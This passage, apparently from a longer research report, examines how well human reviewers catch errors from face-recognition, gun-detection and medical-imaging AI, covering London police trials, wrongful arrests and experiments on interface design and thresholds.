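| 10 | 51% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 27% |

At 10 pixels, the algorithm was wrong on three of 64 pairs. A person who was right half the time, independently of the algorithm, would catch one or two of those errors but fail to confirm about 30 of the 61 correct verdicts. Participants gave little sign of knowing how badly they were doing. Their average certainty was 77% at 10 pixels and 79% at 30 pixels, on a scale where "unsure" counts as 0% and a definite answer as 100%.

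The researchers counted "unsure" as incorrect, so 51% correct doesn't mean that people were guessing, and "unsure" can be the right response to a bad photo. They also picked difficult pairs. Trained examiners with more time might do better, but the blur and awkward angles in real surveillance footage would probably make the task harder for both people and software.

At five pixels, the algorithm did worse than chance and accepted about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different people. The human reviewers were too inaccurate to be a reliable safeguard. At that resolution, a person could help more by rejecting the photo before anyone runs the comparison.

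## What happens when police and security staff act on alerts?

When a camera system flags a face or a gun, police may stop, search or arrest someone within minutes. This process can fail at four points. The detector can raise a false alert, the reviewer can accept it, officers at the scene may not hear that the reviewer rejected it, and they can act on an alert that someone doubts. London's police now record very few false face alerts, mostly because the software raises fewer of them. The worst documented mistakes come from American police searches of stored photos, where detectives arrested people based on a poor match.

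### The London trials of 2016 to 2019

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, held ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six from start to finish and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

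The software raised an alert when two faces had a similarity score of at least 0.55. Officers in a control room then compared the two images and decided, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person. If they accepted the match, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who stopped the person and checked their identity. The table shows what happened to the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed. They give the scores only for the last four deployments.

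| What happened | All six deployments | Last four, score 0.55 to 0.60 | Last four, score 0.61 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the review caught only about half of the false alerts. Some rejections may have been wrong, because nobody checked the identity of people the police let pass. In one case at the last deployment, the control room rejected a match, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway and found that the match was correct.

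Officers accepted the first seven alerts they reviewed, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third observed deployment, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. They then became more willing to disagree, and rejected 16 of the last 35 alerts. They may have learned from experience, since they could find out within minutes, through an identity check, whether a match was right. But some of the later alerts were also easy to reject, including two that matched people of different sexes.

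Speakers at every briefing stressed to officers that an alert alone did not establish someone's identity. At one briefing, however, an officer also called the software "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into" it. Fussey and Murray heard more of this overconfidence at the earlier deployments than at the later ones.

Judging by the scores, a higher threshold would have prevented more mistakes than the reviewers did. If the software had ignored scores below 0.61 in the last four deployments, it would have raised seven alerts instead of 37. Police would have stopped none of the nine wrong people and still found six of the eight right ones. This threshold looks so good partly because it was chosen using the same data, and it would probably separate correct from incorrect matches less neatly in a new set of alerts.

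A correct match could also lead police to the wrong action if the watchlist was out of date. At the first Romford deployment, officers stopped a man whom the software had identified correctly, then learned that the courts had already dealt with his case, which they could not have discovered by comparing two photos.

### From the control room to the street

The reviewers' verdicts did not always determine what happened next. Sometimes the control room radioed a description while its officers were still discussing the match, so that colleagues could start looking before the person disappeared. Police tried to stop the person every time this happened, even when the reviewers eventually rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". At one deployment, officers decided to intervene whenever the reviewers disagreed.

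Equipment failures made matters worse. During a Soho deployment, one officer left the van to catch a matched man while another was still examining the images and concluding that he was probably too old or too young. The first officer was right. In Romford, reviewers had to describe a woman in a black coat with a fur hood on what Fussey and Murray call the coldest day of the winter. A vague description can lead officers to stop the wrong person even when the match is correct, although in this case they lost her.

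At the two Romford deployments, officers in the street also received alerts on handheld devices. The Met intended this as a second check, but the devices also showed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. At the last deployment, officers with these devices made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of the people were on the watchlist and three were not. Street officers often overruled decisions not to intervene, but never decisions to stop someone.

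A second reviewer who can trigger a stop alone increases the number of stops. Suppose each of two reviewers independently accepts 40% of false alerts. If both must agree before anyone acts, 16% of false alerts lead to a stop. If either can trigger a stop, 64% do. Letting either reviewer trigger a stop also finds more of the people on the watchlist, which may be why officers favoured that rule.

### False alerts in London today

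The Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition operationally since 2020. According to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of its annual report, cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and deployments led to 962 arrests. The software raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and they spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

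Those four are the closest thing in the figures to a count of errors that reviewers caught. Reviewers caught at most four of the ten errors (40%), since officers may have failed to find some of the four. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The figures give no sign that reviewers have become better at spotting wrong matches since the trials, when they caught about half at best.

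The software has improved, or the police have set it more strictly. The Met's false-alert rate of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned, which would be tiny even for a mediocre system. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to a reviewer, and it fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site South East Londoner. The alert threshold was 0.64 at the start of 2026, compared with 0.55 in the trials, though scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable.

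At a rate of 0.56%, about one alert in 180 is false. This is the low-prevalence problem again, because false matches are the rare target. A reviewer who catches 40% of them prevents one needless stop in roughly 450 alerts. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the correct matches, about four people on the watchlist are let go over the same number of alerts.

The Met defends its process on the grounds that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* cites 12 false alerts in the previous year, no arrests resulting from them, and more than 2,100 arrests in total from the technology. This is good evidence that the whole process rarely leads to the arrest of the wrong person. It is weaker evidence that the image review works, because most of the false alerts in the annual report passed that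 review. Conversations in the street seem to have protected the people who were wrongly flagged. An officer there can get new evidence by asking for a name or a document, whereas a reviewer sees the same two faces that the software has already compared.

The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), divides alerts into true and false, each confirmed or unconfirmed, and lists arrests and other outcomes. It has no column for what the reviewer decided. The first four entries contain 33 alerts, none of them marked false. They led to 15 arrests, four other outcomes and 14 cases with no action.

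*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) counts 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the system. If there were only about a dozen false alerts, as the log shows, the 925 can't all be mistaken identities. Most were probably correct matches that needed no action, such as people on the watchlist who were obeying a court order. Still, police have no duty to record a stop that consists only of a conversation, so outsiders depend on the Met's own count of its mistakes.

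Eight of the ten people in the annual report's false alerts were Black. Garbett quotes the Met's reply that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 1% of the time, and if it was half, about 5% of the time. The software could produce this pattern even if it recognised Black faces as well as others, because a watchlist with many Black people on it contains more potential look-alikes for Black passers-by.

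Results also differ between deployments. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, where over 470,000 people passed the cameras. A railway trial by the British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces for £320,000. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). A single false match is almost no evidence of how well the reviewers checked alerts.

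The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has audited several police forces' use of facial recognition. It found that trained staff oversaw the process in South Wales and Gwent, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* later described inconsistent compliance across five forces. Such audits establish that a human check exists and follows data protection rules, but they don't measure how many wrong matches it catches. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

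### Officers who doubted the match

On 23 February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that officers doubted whether Thompson was the person they wanted. They questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

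The officers doubted the software, but their doubt had too little effect on what they did, so this isn't a plain case of automation bias. Stopping someone after a doubtful match can be reasonable, since a quick look at a document may settle the question and letting a dangerous suspect go could be much worse than a brief stop. But that reasoning no longer holds once the person has shown good evidence of their identity. An officer who then demands fingerprints is treating the alert as stronger evidence than the documents.

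Thompson received a settlement. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo also challenged the Met's revised policy but lost in April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, had to decide whether the policy put lawful limits on officers' discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, so their ruling is not a finding that officers review matches well.

A new six-month pilot described by the Metropolitan Police could bring the four points of failure closer together by letting a small number of frontline and custody officers start face searches themselves. If the same officer then judges the result and acts on it, no message can get lost between staff, but nobody else will have looked at the match.

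Shop staff can be less careful than police. Between 2012 and 2020, staff at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, confronted customers, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl because face recognition had wrongly flagged them as shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes these incidents and attributes them partly to poor photos and a lack of proper training. Federal regulators later banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

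### Wrongful arrests after searches of stored photos

Detectives who search stored images don't have the person in front of them to ask for identification. They have more time than an officer at a busy station, which should help, but they can also spend that time building a case against the wrong person.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, and it took him two years to clear his name. Police were led to him by facial recognition software, which they had used to search a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists points out that such a photo could not be expected to produce a reliable identification, and that police arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. A careful reviewer could have rejected the photo before the search. Once the software had returned a name, a detective could hardly have told from so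 little of a face that the match was wrong.

Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A reviewer who compared only the two faces could miss this, but anyone who watched the footage and then met Woodruff could not. Police therefore missed at least two chances to catch the mistake, first when they sought her arrest and again when they came to her door.

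In a more recent case, police arrested a grandmother in Tennessee and accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. Police needed to check where she had been at the time of the fraud, rather than look at her face again, and they could have tried to do so before arresting her.

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Many of these departments required officers to corroborate a match first. Some of the people arrested may well have been guilty, so the finding is evidence that officers skipped checks, but it doesn't show how many arrests were mistaken.

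British police also search stored images, and the Met says a human always reviews a possible match. Infosecurity Magazine reports that forces complied less well with data protection rules in these searches than in live deployments. The ICO, the regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it earlier about a historical bias in the algorithm that forces use to search the Police National Database.

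### How a line-up can seem to confirm a match

After a face recognition search, detectives often put the candidate's photo in a line-up with several others and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, this is weaker confirmation of the software's match than it seems, because the software and the witness both choose people for looking like the culprit. An innocent look-alike is therefore more likely to be picked than the other people in the line-up.

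Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect half of the time, and an innocent one at the rates found in the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, about 20% for a close look-alike and 8% for anyone else. If the detective thinks there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty, a positive identification should raise that chance to about 71% if the software found the suspect by resemblance, and to about 86% if police found the suspect in some other way. If the software's match was poor and the chance of guilt was one in ten before the identification, there is still a 78% chance afterward that police have the wrong person.

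The calculation assumes a fair line-up and a witness who really remembers the culprit, but neither is guaranteed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that officers have sometimes made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's result. In Gatlin's case, according to the *Washington Post*, the victim had suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing of the attack. He did not choose Gatlin at first, and a detective steered him towards doing so.

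Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. He had become a suspect after a software search with a poor surveillance image, and a security contractor had then picked him from a line-up. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's video, so she was comparing Williams's photo with the same footage that the software had used. Her choice therefore added only a second opinion about a poor image. When officers later showed Williams the image, he held it beside his face to show that it was someone else.

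A detective who trusts a line-up like this may not be showing automation bias in the strict sense, since a human witness seems to have confirmed the match. The software's mistake now appears in the case as eyewitness evidence. Judges and jurors may find it harder to recognise in that form, particularly if nobody tells them that the investigation began with a face search.

### Nine known cases and an unknown total

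As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition errors, mostly of Black people. The New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it. These two numbers can't be combined into even a rough error rate, so they don't show that errors are very rare.

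The count of nine includes only cases that came to light, which usually requires the arrested person to learn that police used face recognition, prove that they were somewhere else or are someone else, and attract the attention of a lawyer or reporter. The count may miss people who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, and it probably misses people whom police questioned for an hour and released.

There is also no count of the errors that reviewers caught. When an examiner looks at a candidate list and decides that nobody on it is the suspect, no arrest follows and there is nothing to report. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether reviewers stop half of the false matches or 99%. The cases do show that errors reviewers miss can persist despite evidence that plainly contradicts them, sometimes for months.

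The Federation of American Scientists doubts that adding a human reviewer is enough, and the laboratory evidence on face matching supports this doubt. But police could have prevented several of these arrests without any skill at matching faces. If someone had been responsible for checking, a visible pregnancy or an alibi would have ruled out the suspect.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

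On 20 October 2025, a camera system that uses AI to detect guns flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

The school district's safety team looked at the images, saw no gun and correctly cancelled the alert. The school's principal had also received the alert but missed the cancellation, and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. The officers who came were therefore responding to a report from a school, and had not been told that reviewers had already dismissed the alert.

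Omnilert, which makes the system, said afterwards that it had worked as intended by showing a possible threat to people who could verify it quickly. That is a fair description of events up to the cancellation, but it omits that the principal could set off a police response without knowing the reviewers' verdict. A school could hold each alert until someone has reviewed it, but that would delay the response to a real gun. If it sends the alert to everyone at once, any cancellation has to reach all of them, and the police if someone has already called them.

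## Which changes to the screen and the order of work help people catch errors?

A designer can change when the checker sees the machine's output, what form it takes and what other information appears beside it. Several of these changes make people less likely to accept wrong output, but they often also slow people down or make them less willing to accept correct output. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments. The popular advice to judge before looking at the AI's output has weaker support than one might expect.

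### Judging before seeing the AI

A radiologist who reads a mammogram before the software's marks appear has to search the whole breast, because they don't yet know which parts the software will leave unmarked. They also form their own judgment, which they can then compare with the software's. But they may stick to that judgment when the software is right as well as when it is wrong.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

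The researchers looked separately at findings on which experts rarely disagree, since the correct answers are most reliable there. When the AI was right about these, judging first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94%, and the extra errors were false alarms, not missed findings. When the AI was wrong, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are uncertain because the study had so few people.

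Judging first didn't take longer, but the radiologists made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports similar reluctance among people reading product reviews, who often didn't change their opinion at all when an AI summary came after the reviews.

Breast radiologists changed their minds much more often in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), as described by AuntMinnieEurope. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with a heatmap as well. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. Before the heatmaps were added, the radiologists followed 65 of 180 wrong suggestions (36.1%) when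 they saw the suggestion first. When they saw it second, they gave up a correct judgment for the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

A difference of four cases could easily be chance. The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The first may include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without the AI's suggestion, especially when it was only one step from the right one, while the second counts only those who switched. The AI may therefore have caused no fewer errors when it came second. Some of these errors would be harmless in practice, since BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both mean that the woman needs no further tests.

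*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, found no benefit from judging first in face matching either. In its first experiment, 74 people judged pairs of faces, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 95% of the time. On the pairs the system got wrong, the reported changes imply that people were right about 78% of the time at first, but only 65% after seeing the verdict. In an earlier study, people who saw the verdict from the start were right 68% of the time on such pairs. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two procedures, and the difference between 65% and 68% could be due to chance.

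In Aubreville's pathology experiment, experts' estimates moved about halfway, or slightly more, towards the AI's. The AI still influenced them when its advice was poor, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

The best argument for having radiologists judge an image before they see the software's marks is that they search it without knowing where the software found something. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2004) in which marks had little effect on radiologists who had already interpreted the image. When the marks and the image appeared together, radiologists found fewer of the unmarked targets. Judging first can't protect an officer reviewing a face alert in the same way, because the alert itself shows what the system decided.

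### Delays and advice on request

Asking for a judgment first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a habitual response and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with two others. One showed people the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the other made them wait 30 seconds for it.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. All the groups with AI also saw an explanation listing the ingredients the AI had recognised and giving figures for the suggested replacements.

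| Result | No AI | AI and explanation shown at once | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions prevented some errors, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Results did not clearly differ between judging first, waiting for the AI's answer and having to ask for it.

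Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people with forcing functions made less use of the AI when it was right. By a rough calculation, they chose the right ingredient for about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's output immediately. If those figures held for other AI systems, forcing functions would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. They could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

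People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. A 30-second wait would roughly double the time Taib's readers spent on a mammogram, unless they used the wait to read it.

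Advice on request has had some success in radiology. Kneusel and Mozer cite work by Hupse and colleagues (2013) on software that gives a score for a location in the image when the radiologist asks about it. Radiologists were better at telling tumours from normal tissue with this software than with traditional marks. However, the software doesn't help with tumours in locations the radiologist never asks about.

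### Heatmaps and other explanations

Explanations are meant to help checkers see when the machine's reasoning has gone wrong, and the heatmaps in Pesapane's experiment seemed to do this. With heatmaps, radiologists followed 17.8% of the wrong suggestions they saw first, compared with 36.1% without them, and wrongly revised 17.2% of their judgments, compared with 33.9%. The reductions were largest among the least experienced radiologists.

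The researchers' statistical model gives a smaller effect. Its adjusted odds ratio for suggestions seen first is 0.56, which would reduce 36% to about 24%, a fall of a third rather than a half. The experiment also had only six readers, two at each level of experience.

The heatmaps always came in the last round, which is a more serious problem. By then, the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had already used an AI whose suggestions were often wrong. They may have remembered some cases or learned to distrust the AI. Either could have reduced both kinds of error even if the heatmaps had no effect. The gaps of at least a month between rounds make memory less likely to matter, but they wouldn't undo any distrust of the AI. If half of the radiologists had used the heatmaps before they used the AI without them, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from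 the effect of the order.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch with a heatmap. The researchers shifted the AI's category but presumably kept its original heatmap, so a radiologist could have seen a highly suspicious category beside a heatmap that showed nothing to justify it. A real AI mistake affects both the category and the heatmap, so the two are more likely to agree.

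Other experiments are less encouraging. The radiographers in Rainey's experiment also saw heatmaps, but the AI's feedback didn't make them more accurate when the AI was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which annotated chest X-rays clearly helped doctors from other specialties but helped radiologists only slightly. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit in mammography, but only four readers took part, and they began with unaided readings.

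Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't examine its content. Their own experiment can't test this, since nobody saw the AI's suggestions without an explanation, but it does show that an explanation can fail to prevent over-reliance. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend explanations as a remedy in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

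One way to reconcile these results is that explanations help when they make checking cheaper. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, accepting the error would cost *L*, and a check that would reveal it costs *k* in effort. The check is worthwhile only if

*pL* > *k*

If an explanation halves the effort of checking a machine's result, the check becomes worthwhile at half the error rate. Software that links each ridge detail in a crime-scene fingerprint to the same detail in the candidate's print would let an examiner check the links one by one. But if a heatmap shows that the software relied on the area around the eyes, a face examiner still has to make the same comparison as before.

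People don't always catch errors that are easy to check, though. Buçinca's participants could have caught the AI's errors in a few seconds by noticing that its list of ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrates. Yet they chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI's output appeared immediately. Missing items are easy to overlook. A heatmap has the same weakness when the AI misses a tumour, because it doesn't highlight the area where the tumour is.

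### Boxes, shading and scores

A box around part of an image is a yes-or-no signal. The checker can't tell whether the software was nearly certain or its score barely passed the threshold, and areas that scored just below the threshold look the same as areas with no sign of a target. A graded signal, such as darker shading for higher scores, shows these differences.

Kneusel and Mozer tested two kinds of highlighting by asking people to find McDonald's restaurants in satellite photos. A neural network scored every part of each photo. People saw red boxes around places that scored at least 0.5, red shading that grew stronger with the score, or no highlighting. In one experiment, 90 people could keep clicking until they found the restaurant or gave up. In another, 90 people had only one attempt per photo.

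| Result | No highlighting | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, unlimited attempts | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, one attempt | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time before giving up on an empty photo, unlimited attempts | 9.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

People with shading found more restaurants even among those that scored below 0.5, which had no box. This matters because a missing mark is the hardest output to check. But people took about two seconds longer on each empty photo with shading than with boxes, an increase of almost a fifth, and nearly all images in a screening programme are empty. With one attempt per photo, both kinds of highlighting led people to report more restaurants that weren't there, and shading's advantage in d′ over boxes was borderline.

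Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) also found that people did better with graded signals when searching for a target among clusters of coloured dots. According to Kneusel and Mozer, the darkness of a ring around each cluster showed the software's confidence. By contrast, Bartlett and McCarley's participants gained little from seeing how strong an aid's evidence was. The tasks may explain the difference. A graded signal can guide a search to places worth examining, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged each image as a whole and had to decide how much weight to give the aid.

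The evidence for graded signals comes mostly from people without relevant expertise, and two-thirds of the satellite photos contained a restaurant. Other changes of format may not help. Patterson and Kunar (2024, *The message matters*) replaced marks on mammograms with a message beside the image, so that nothing covered the tissue or drew the eye to one place. People still relied on the message too much, but they missed fewer tumours when it was definite and appeared only to report a possible cancer. Mueller and colleagues found that when people compared single pairs of faces, similarity scores made them less inclined to answer "match" than verdicts did, but no more accurate.

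### Choosing the threshold

The threshold chosen for a yes-or-no signal affects people's judgments as well as the number of alerts. In the veterinary experiment, a red triangle appeared beside findings that the AI scored at 0.6 or higher. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 0.6 and 48% of those just above it, even though the screen also showed the exact scores.

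For radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. They had made nearly all of these decisions before seeing any triangles, so the findings above the threshold must have looked more convincing even without them. The triangle probably accounts for about half of the jump in the other group. A small difference in score therefore led to a large difference in diagnosis when the scores fell on either side of the threshold a developer had chosen.

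In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The radiologist dismisses 10% of true alerts and 80% of false ones, and finds 40% of the tumours the detector leaves unmarked. If the programme lowers the detector's threshold until sensitivity reaches 95%, and d′ stays the same, specificity falls to 90%.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
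|---|---|---|
| Tumours the detector misses | 5 | 2.5 |
| False alerts | 498 | 995 |
| Tumours found after the check | 42.5 | 43.75 |
| Healthy women recalled after an alert | 100 | 199 |

The programme finds 1.25 more tumours and recalls about 99 more healthy women. The extra reading time is small by comparison. In Taib's experiment, cases with four or more marks took nine seconds longer to read than cases with none. If each additional false alert adds nine seconds, the total is about 75 minutes per 10,000 women.

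This assumes the radiologist responds to each alert as before. But the share of alerts that are correct has fallen from about 8% to under 5%, and people tend to dismiss alerts more readily when more of them are false. If the radiologist now dismisses 13% of true alerts instead of 10%, they find no more tumours than before.

Experiments with radiologists suggest that a detector's missed targets and false marks both affect whether its marks help. According to Kneusel and Mozer, Zheng and colleagues (2001) found that marks helped when the software found 90% of targets and made an average of 0.5 false marks per image. When it found fewer targets or made more false marks, radiologists did worse with the marks than without them, mainly because they missed more unmarked targets. The software in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, an older mammography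 study, made about 2.5 false marks per case at a threshold where it caught about 85% of masses and 98% of calcium deposits.

Taib and colleagues, whose readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, recommend calibrating thresholds for people who read with AI. The best threshold for the software alone may not be the best for readers using it. To choose one, a programme would have to test several thresholds with its own readers and decide how many needless recalls it would accept to find one more cancer.

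### Lists without ranks, scores or biographies

Examiners who search face and fingerprint databases may see the software's ranking and scores, and the candidates' names and criminal records, alongside the images. Designers can shuffle the list and hide the scores, names and criminal records.

The evidence is strongest for hiding candidates' biographies from the person checking. Stewart and Kukucka found that participants most often chose the candidate with similar past convictions. They also describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The new information must have contributed, unless the examiners were simply inconsistent. Such effects are usually larger when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in surveillance images.

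Telling people to ignore the information may not work. In four experiments, *Verifying unfamiliar identities* tested people who compared two names before they compared two faces, as someone checking a passport might. When the names matched, people were more likely to say that the faces matched, even when researchers had told them not to rely on the names. Comparing expiry dates had no such effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also concludes that irrelevant context can influence decisions about faces.

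The case for hiding scores permanently is weaker. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, scores affected people's similarity ratings but not their choices, and a score can contain useful information. But as with a criminal record, an examiner who sees the score first may count it twice. Showing the score only after the examiner has recorded a judgment keeps it from influencing the comparison.

The case for shuffling is weaker still. Some fingerprint examiners recommend it, but the examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study missed more matches on reordered lists. But they didn't know that anyone had changed the order, and may have dismissed candidates near the bottom because they trusted the software's apparent ranking or the low scores. An examiner who knows the order is random and sees no scores has no reason to do this, so the result may not apply to openly shuffled lists.

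Forensic scientists have a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for releasing information in stages. The examiner first studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows. They see the suspect's sample only after that, so they can't unconsciously look for features in the evidence that fit the suspect. Other relevant information comes later, and the examiner documents any change of mind. Information that isn't needed for the comparison, such as a confession, stays hidden.

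The experiments on judging first suggest that people may still defer to the later information. Even if judging first prevents no errors, the record is useful because a supervisor or a court can see what the examiner thought beforehand and what changed their mind.

### Redesigning an eight-candidate screen

Suppose a police examiner uploads a surveillance photo, and the software always returns the eight most similar faces from a database. It lists them in order of similarity, with scores, names and criminal records, and the examiner clicks on one. The table describes a redesigned screen step by step. "This task" means choosing from a list of possible face matches.

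| Step | Change | Evidence | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The examiner describes the surveillance photo, and can reject it as too poor, before the search | Only inferred | Some usable photos will be lost |
| 2 | The software shows only faces above a threshold, so the list may be shorter or empty | Tested in this task, but only with lists of 10 to 100 faces | Some true matches will fall below the threshold |
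| 3 | The screen hides names and criminal records | Tested in this task, with three candidates and untrained people | The examiner may lose useful facts, such as age when the photo was taken |
| 4 | The screen hides scores at first | Tested in this task, with no clear effect on choices | Probably little benefit alone |
| 5 | The software shuffles the list and tells the examiner so | Tested elsewhere, on fingerprints, without telling examiners | May increase misses |
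| 6 | The examiner answers "same", "different" or "can't tell" for every face | Only inferred | More time per list |
| 7 | The software saves the answers, then shows the scores and records any changes | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results | Examiners may ignore good scores or give way to bad ones |
| 8 | The detective, not the examiner, combines the result with the criminal record | Only inferred | The detective may give the match too much weight |

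Hiding the criminal records is the best-supported change and has almost no downside. The screen should still show the date of each photo so that the examiner can allow for ageing. A threshold is also well worth adding, because a fixed list of eight always contains at least seven wrong faces, and eight when the person isn't in the database.

Answering separately for every face is likely to take the most time. If each comparison takes 10 seconds, a full list takes 80 seconds, compared with the 18 seconds that White's passport staff had in their timed experiment. Someone who checks 60 lists a day would spend 80 minutes on them instead of 18. Shorter lists would save some of this time.

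Police forces should test shuffling directly before adopting it. A force could give examiners lists with known answers, shuffle a random half of them, clearly label the shuffled ones, and count both missed matches and false identifications. If shuffling increased misses without preventing false identifications, the force could leave the list in the software's order and keep the other changes.

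## Do training, accountability, second checkers and legal duties help?

People who have learned about automation bias, or have practised with a machine that fails, make fewer errors of some kinds but not others. Accountability has helped in some experiments but made no difference in another. A second checker helps less than one might expect. From December 2027, European law will require that people who oversee high-risk AI can stay alert to automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

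### Instruction about automation bias

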